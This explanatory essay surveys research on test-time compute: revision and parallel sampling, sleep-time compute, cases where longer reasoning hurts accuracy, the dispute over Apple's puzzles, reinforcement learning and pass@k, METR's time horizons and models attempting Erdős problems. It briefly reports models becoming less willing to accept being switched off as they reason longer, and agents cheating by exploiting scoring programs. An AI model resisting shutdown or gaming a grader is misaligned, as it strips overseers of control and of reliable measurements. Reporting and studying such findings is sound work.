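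Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers, since just asking a model to correct itself does little. Accuracy rose with successive revisions, but the model also turned about 38 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, so they used a vote or a scoring network to choose among the versions. Easy problems benefited most from a single series of revisions, and harder ones from a mixture of serial and parallel tries. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat the best of 256 parallel samples with 64. They acknowledge that the 64 doesn't include the 2,048 samples per problem they used to measure difficulty.

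They then tested whether a small model that thinks longer can replace one about 14 times larger. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the same total compute lets the smaller model write

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as many tokens per question. Here R is the number of tokens the model will write over its whole period of use, divided by the number it was trained on. For M = 14, the smaller model can write about 258 times as many tokens if R is 0.16, but only about 16 times as many if R is 22. A model that people use heavily therefore has less compute to spare for each question.

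On easy and medium problems, or when R was low, the small model with extra thinking usually did better. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little and the larger model was the better use of compute. Jones had found that training and thinking could be traded at a fairly steady rate in Hex, but in mathematics the rate depended on how hard the problem was for the model. The comparison slightly favours the small model, because the large one gave a single answer with no extra thinking.

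Brown and colleagues got their most practical result on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one try at each, and at least one of 250 tries succeeded for 56 per cent. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one try. Repeated tries could also be cheaper than a better model:

| Model | Tries | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
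| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

For most models and tasks, the share of problems solved in k tries roughly followed exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Fitting this curve to the SWE-bench results for 1 and 250 tries gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. On that curve, 1,000 tries would solve about 65 per cent of the problems, only nine percentage points more than 250 tries, with four times as much compute.

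### Reasoning models since o1

Other developers soon trained their own reasoning models. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, reported that models trained to think longer did better on every task it covered, though the gains varied.

Whether serial or parallel thinking is more efficient depends on whether computation or time is scarcer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems. A single longer chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but a vote among parallel chains could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the chains ran at the same time. Parallel thinking will therefore look better when models are compared with people by hours than when they are compared by operations.

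Longer thinking has helped less with questions that depend on knowing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking longer did not reliably improve accuracy on these questions and could reduce it. The fixed-information view would predict this. If nothing a model has learned implies where an obscure politician was born, more thinking can't reveal the birthplace, just as it can't reveal the sex of the third sibling.

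In the doctoral thesis *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (May 2026), Snell argues that more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) improves the hardest kinds of reasoning too slowly to be practical on its own. But Snell also notes that test-time compute makes people wait for the answer, and that the model repeats much of the same work when it gets related questions.

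One remedy in the thesis is context distillation. The model first solves problems with detailed instructions and room to write out its working, and is then trained to give the same answers directly. In one example, it learns to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches in a similar way.

### Working before the question arrives

The other remedy is sleep-time compute, which Lin, Snell and colleagues introduced in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). A model often has the background material long before anyone asks about it, as when a programmer keeps returning to the same code. While it would otherwise be idle, the model reads the material, guesses what people might ask, and writes down inferences that could be useful. When a question arrives, the model answers from these notes and needs less time to think.

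To test this, Lin and colleagues split school-level maths word problems and 60 AIME problems into a background part and a question. Models with notes needed about a fifth as many test-time tokens to reach the same accuracy. More work on the notes raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on the word problems and 18 per cent on the AIME problems. Accuracy was also higher with notes than with parallel sampling that used the same number of test-time tokens, even when a perfect verifier picked the right sample.

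When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. This assumes that a token costs ten times as much when someone is waiting for it, so the cost can fall even if the model uses no less compute. Suppose a model normally writes 1,000 tokens for each of ten questions, but needs only 200 for each if it writes 10,000 tokens of notes beforehand. The total rises from 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, but at those prices the cost per question falls by 70 per cent.

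Writing notes on the background before the question arrived helped most when the question was easy to predict from that background. The notes did little for o1, and on the word problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without them when given large test-time budgets. Lin and colleagues suspect that notes written for every likely question distract the model from the actual one. Timing only the answer leaves out the compute used to write the notes, just as it leaves out the compute used in training.

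### When longer thinking makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In the simplest, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then irrelevant probabilities or computer code, then a question about how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90 per cent when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80 per cent when it was code. Its reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

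OpenAI's o3 was harder to distract but tended to misjudge questions that looked familiar. One question mentioned the 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it, although the answer was one. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. The error came from information the model already had, and more thinking gave it more chances to misapply it.

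In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which were plausible but much weaker predictors. This mostly stopped when the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades.

These results are hard to interpret, because a confused model may both write more and make more errors. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* that correct solutions were often shorter than wrong ones to the same question, but this doesn't show that a wrong solution would have been right if the model had stopped sooner. Gema and colleagues ran two versions of their tests. In one, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose, took five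 answers to each question and ranked them by length.

The second version is more open to this problem, and it often showed the larger decline. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as its own chosen length increased, but it showed no such fall when the experimenters set the budget. The decline on logic puzzles was also clearer when models chose the length. Confusion may therefore explain much of the effect, but it can't easily explain the fall in Claude Opus 4's counting accuracy, which appeared in both versions.

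Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that longer thinking can reduce accuracy, but not that it usually does. They also asked models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76. These questions have no correct answer, but the results show that extra thinking can change a model's stated preferences as well as its accuracy.

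Better training can remove some of these declines. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model did much worse on questions about sound when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised unnecessary length, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. In an earlier kind of inverse scaling, larger models did worse on certain tasks, but when researchers tested still larger models on eleven of those tasks, performance recovered on six. The declines from longer reasoning may also prove partly temporary, since Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 that developers have since replaced.

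### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that current reasoning models have a limit that more thinking does not overcome. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

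Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning, using 25 samples for each size of puzzle and allowing up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference.

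*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared the same month, argues that the scoring confused an inability to reason with an inability to write out a very long answer. In preliminary tests, models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked for a program that would print the moves. The reply also points out that failing to solve some of the River Crossing puzzles was not a mistake, because they have no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

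The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length is right for very large puzzles, since 15 disks take 32,767 moves and the budget allowed fewer than two tokens for each. But the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the budget allowed about 250 tokens for each of the 255 moves. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. Asking for a program also tests something different, because the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model can recall it without being able to carry out the steps reliably.

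A small, constant error rate could explain much of the collapse. A model that makes a mistake on one move in 200 will solve the five-disk puzzle about 86 per cent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 28 per cent and the ten-disk puzzle less than 1 per cent, even though it reasons equally well about each move in all three. A longer chain of thought would help only if the model used it to check its moves.

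This explanation doesn't account for some results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth move with twelve. It could also solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few examples. If so, the information the models started with would matter more than the number of steps.

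*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on the same puzzles, notes that the models may have reduced their effort because they recognised that they could not finish. If so, the experiment did not show what the models could do with the full budget.

A later test of a small model shows one way these failures happen. *BeyondBench* (2025) gave the seven-disk puzzle to Qwen3-4B without its reasoning mode. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. Seven disks take 127 moves and six take 63, so the model may have confused the two puzzles. The test confirms that a small model can fail in this way, but it isn't evidence about the best models of 2026.

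### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the reasoning in its successful tries more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

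The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up as the number of tries, k, grew, and could overtake them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training had made some of those paths harder to find.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves A in 5 per cent of tries and B in 1 per cent. Training raises A to 80 per cent and reduces B to zero. With one try at each problem, the trained model averages 40 per cent and the base model 3 per cent. With 256 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, so it averages 96 per cent, while the trained model averages 50 per cent because it never solves B.

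A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, gave at least one right answer to 57 per cent of MATH problems when given 10,000 tries at each. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so luck probably explains much of this. But they also read 105 chains of reasoning that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the accepted answers on easier word problems, and found over 90 per cent of them valid. Base models can therefore produce some real solutions, though rarely, but pass@k alone can't show how many.

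Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary models given equal numbers of tokens. The two did about equally well on MATH problems, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with a larger lead in 2025. The AIME results may partly reflect models having seen the older problems in training, since people did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The puzzle results are better evidence that reasoning training adds something, although the models may also have differed in other parts of their training.

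*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raises both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's. The method finds problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. The gains appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. But the teacher's guidance is new information, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can extend what a model can solve.

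On present evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to raise the frequency of solutions that the base model could already produce occasionally. Whether this counts as adding ability depends on how intelligence is defined with respect to compute. If a base model finds a solution once in 256 tries and the trained model finds it almost every time, training has removed the need for about 256 tries. That counts for little under the information-only version of the fixed-information view, but for a great deal under the information-and-compute version. The improvement matters even more when there is no verifier to pick out the base model's one right answer from the 255 wrong ones.

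Reinforcement learning can improve a program far beyond its starting ability in some settings. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and became stronger than any person. Every game of Go has a winner, so even a very weak program gets useful feedback from playing itself. But a language model that fails a mathematics problem every time gets no reward to learn from. It needs many more tries, easier problems that lead up to the hard one, or a hint from someone who knows the answer.

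## METR's time horizon: people and AI systems on tasks of the same length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, compares them with people, whereas the experiments on reasoning models mostly compared different models or different budgets. METR times skilled professionals on a set of computer tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. METR then calculates the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

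### From timed experts to one number

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the solver reads four file names and picks the shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In a nine-minute task, the solver finds and fixes a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, the solver speeds up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Software scores every task.

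METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, gave them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and used researchers' estimates of length for 21 tasks.

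Each agent then tried each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task for people, h is the agent's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 50 per cent chance on a two-hour task, 80 per cent on a 30-minute task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

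A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

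METR also doesn't count a set of separate jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. Long tasks need serial thinking, and a typical one is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the solver has to remember what they have already tried.

The time horizon doesn't fully match either version of the fixed-information view. METR gives people and agents the same instructions, but it can't equalise what they knew beforehand and doesn't try to equalise compute. Each agent has a limit on tokens and time, and METR checks afterwards that the agent had enough tokens. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty, in human hours, of the tasks an agent can do when its token and time limits are generous.

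### The trend since 2019

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 207 days since then. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, which gave these results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
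| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

With this suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old suite had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the choice of tasks matters. In March, METR (2026) also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

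This growth came from new models, so it isn't direct evidence that a given model does better when it runs for longer. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning, better use of tools and an ability to adapt to mistakes. They read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, and in 12 the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1 went wrong this way, though o1 gave up too early in 16. An agent that repeats a failed action gains nothing from another hour, so better training seems to have made extra time more useful.

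By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite could no longer measure the best models reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* said that Mythos had completed some tasks that would take people roughly 16 hours. That is a much weaker claim than a 16-hour horizon, because a model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. In the original tests, o3 completed several tasks of more than four hours with a horizon of less than two.

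In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. An agent can cheat, for instance, by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, a larger difference than that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate and the 16-hour estimate for Mythos. Someone who wants the work done would presumably prefer an estimate that treats cheating as failure.

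Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a second-hand summary of the main results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

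### How good are the human times?

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and estimated the other 26. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. A claim that an agent can do a week's work therefore depends heavily on someone's judgement of how long that work would take a person.

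In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks. METR leaves out the failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people, but it counts an agent's failures against the agent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the human failures into account raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A task that half the experts fail is harder than the times of the successful attempts suggest, so completing it should count for more.

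In the same analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours 15 minutes, but the trend would hardly change, because the error would affect all the models alike. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

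A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

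### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned o3's budget on ARC-AGI, proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success in his 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

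p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so the agent succeeds 25 per cent of the time at twice its horizon and about 6 per cent at four times. This is the same reasoning that made a small, constant error rate so damaging in the Tower of Hanoi.

The model makes a prediction that anyone can check. Setting p to 0.8 gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h,

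so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes.

Other AI models deviate from Ord's half-life model in the same direction as Opus 4.5, though by less. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times shorter. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 falls much more gradually than the half-life curve. For tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts a 93% success rate and METR's curve about 79%. For tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the predictions are 0.1% and about 21%, respectively.

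This is good evidence against a single failure rate that applies to every task, but it is not evidence that the failure rate changes during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. Suppose that half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours, with a constant risk per minute within each task. Over the whole suite, the agent's 50% horizon would be about 118 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks that were about two hours long and never solved another third, which suggests that real suites are mixed in this way.

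The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is also uncertain. The interval around 289 minutes runs from 110 to 1,268, and if the true value were 110, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes instead of 93. Fithian's result adds to the doubt about the 27 minutes. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI, a small change in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon from one of those lengths to the other.

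To test Ord's model properly, researchers would need to find out at what point in a long task agents make the mistakes that ruin it. If agents get better at noticing and repairing errors, their risk of failure per minute should fall, and extra time would help them more than the model implies.

### What larger budgets buy

GPT-5's results give a rough idea of how far repeated attempts could help. If it succeeds in half its runs on the middle third of tasks, its overall success rate with one attempt per task is 50 per cent. Six attempts per task, with a perfect verifier to pick the right one, would raise this to 66 per cent. More attempts would add less than one percentage point, however many there were, unless GPT-5 had a very small chance of solving some of the tasks it failed in every run.

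Scores can also level off within a single long run. The best-known comparison with people is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which supplied seven of METR's tasks, all machine-learning research problems. When people and agents each had two hours for a problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the people scored twice as high as the best agents. Those agents date from 2024, and people probably now need much more time to overtake the best agents. But the reversal shows that a score at one time budget can be a poor guide to the score at another.

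Ord also calculates an hourly cost for AI agents that can be compared with a wage. He divides the money spent on a task by the hours a person would need for it. An agent that spends $30 on a three-hour task, for instance, costs $10 an hour. If it succeeds only half the time and its owner runs it until it succeeds, the expected cost is $60, or $20 an hour.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026), Ord applied this to METR's plots of horizon against spending. A model's horizon grows quickly with the first dollars spent and then flattens, so the longest tasks it can manage are the most expensive per hour. He found tentative evidence that hourly costs were rising from model to model, and that some were approaching the cost of a human engineer. If he is right, the published horizons increasingly reflect what agents can do at a price few customers would pay. The fall in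 prices on the first two ARC tests suggests that the high cost of any given level of ability may not last long.

### Hours, money or attempts

In this invented example, a person and an AI agent try to fix a bug in a program, and a reliable test shows whether the fix works. The person takes four hours per attempt, succeeds 80 per cent of the time and charges $100 an hour. The agent takes half an hour per attempt, succeeds 30 per cent of the time and costs $200 per attempt. The agent's attempts are independent of one another.

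| Matched on | Person | Agent | More likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (one each) | 80% | 30% | Person |
| Hours (four each) | one attempt, 80% | eight attempts, 94% | Agent |
| Money ($400 each) | one attempt, 80% | two attempts, 51% | Person |

Skill at fixing faults stays the same in every row of this example. The result for a given amount of money also depends on the price of computing. If the agent's price fell to $40 an attempt, $400 would buy ten attempts, which would give it a 97 per cent chance of success.

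The agent wins on hours only because its attempts are independent. If it always fixed three of every ten kinds of fault and never fixed the other seven, its chance of success would stay at 30 per cent however many times it tried, and the person would win in every row.

Each way of matching suits a different purpose. A hospital whose records system has just failed cares about hours, and an employer deciding whom to hire cares about money. Someone who wants to know whether a person or an AI system reasons better about the fault might prefer equal attempts, but an attempt isn't a fixed amount of thinking. METR's method records how long people take when they succeed and how often agents succeed with a generous allowance, without matching the two on hours, money or attempts.

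### What people learn on the job

METR's contractors see each problem for the first time, so they work more slowly than people who know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 50 minutes to three hours. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

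Most of the maintainers' advantage must come from the information they started with, since they had already spent months learning where things were and why earlier repairs had failed. The time a person spends working on a system helps solve the current problem and also makes the next one quicker to solve. An agent that starts every task afresh gets only the first benefit. METR uses one month of work as a milestone partly because a new employee takes about that long to learn enough to be useful.

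METR counts a month as 167 working hours. An agent that runs day and night gets about 730 hours in a calendar month, so the same calendar deadline gives it more than four times as long as a person. Counting only working hours leaves out a person's nights and weekends, even though the person may have useful ideas then.

The comparison also leaves out colleagues. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs involve other people. A colleague can contribute knowledge as well as labour, as Grossmann did when he showed Einstein the mathematics of curved spaces. METR's timings don't show how much faster its contractors would have been working in pairs or with someone to ask.

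### Office work and judgement

If context makes this much difference, agents should have much shorter horizons on the everyday work of experts. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. He estimates the 80% horizon on this work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

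If the companies' task lengths measure how long tasks take employees who know the work, the difference between contractors and maintainers could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18 in this gap, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a difference of up to ten times, and attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. Kwa and colleagues had found some support for this in their own suite, where agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Naam, however, finds that the gap is widening, which is harder to explain by employees' familiarity with the work.

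METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths varied greatly between areas.

The November update included some tasks that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use, and another in which they graded philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the proposed tests useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR doesn't yet have enough of these tasks to say how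 quickly models are improving at them. Giving models more attempts would also help less on this kind of work, because someone would have to read every proposal to find out whether any was good.

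## Open mathematical problems attempted under a fixed budget

Mathematics is a good test of the scaling view partly because a program can check a proof, whereas someone has to read a model's philosophical argument to judge it. The axioms and the published literature are also available to everyone, and solvers don't need to run experiments. As with factoring, they can find the answer by deduction alone, unless the axioms neither prove nor refute the statement.

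### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, made 68 of these problems into a test (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Bloom chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

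A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can run programs, use algebra software and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access or human help. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the right statement without adding any assumptions.

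These rules fix the allowed actions and cap test-time compute, at least in dollars. They don't equalise training compute or prior knowledge across models.

Epoch AI tested five models on open mathematical problems and published the results on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture in 16 hours for $247 and disproved another in 15 hours for $218. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none of the problems.

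The $300 also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can be much more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library. The scores may therefore understate how much mathematics the models can do.

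### What a solved problem costs

Astra solved two problems in its first 68 attempts, which were capped at $300 each and so cost at most $20,400 in total, or $10,200 per solution. Epoch AI then gave Astra many more attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems for more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. If the first two solutions cost about $20,000 in total, the other three cost about $67,000 each.

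Attempts in the official run could cost more than the set limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's prices, attempts that reached the limit cost $545 to $572, and the whole run cost about $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, for $405, which Epoch AI left out of the score. With that solution included, the run cost about $12,000 per solution. If the $220,000 includes the run at Astra's prices, the two remaining solutions cost over $90,000 each.

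The rising cost per solution suggests that extra attempts had diminishing returns, but it doesn't give a reliable rate. Most later attempts were at problems Astra had already failed to solve, so the cost per solution would have risen even if Astra reasoned equally well throughout. Some of the money also went on solving the same problems again. The budgets and software varied too much to show whether longer attempts or more attempts helped.

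Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, between two and five at each, and all of them failed. If its average chance of success per attempt had been above 1.7 per cent, all 172 would have failed less than one time in twenty.

Astra's 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, about 2 per cent of all spending. A published cost per solution therefore depends mostly on whether it includes the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presented ten results by an internal version of Astra. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten. Willison (2026) took the figure to mean less than $2,000 per solution, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems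 it spent money on without success.

| What the figure covers | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem | Includes failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's official run, at the $300 limit | 2 | at most $10,200 | yes |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra | 5 | over $44,000 | yes |
| Astra's successful attempts only | 5 | about $910 | no |
| OpenAI's ten results of August | 10 | about $200, or up to $2,000 | no |

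### How Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture

One of the five solutions is short enough to follow. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points. For trees with four points, this means more than n edges are enough. A graph made of separate triangles has exactly n edges but no four connected points, so the bound can't be lowered to n edges. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and an easy argument covers graphs with twice as many edges.

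Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the n points in a row in every possible order, and each time count how many points share an edge with the first one. Each of the graph's m edges has two ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orders, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
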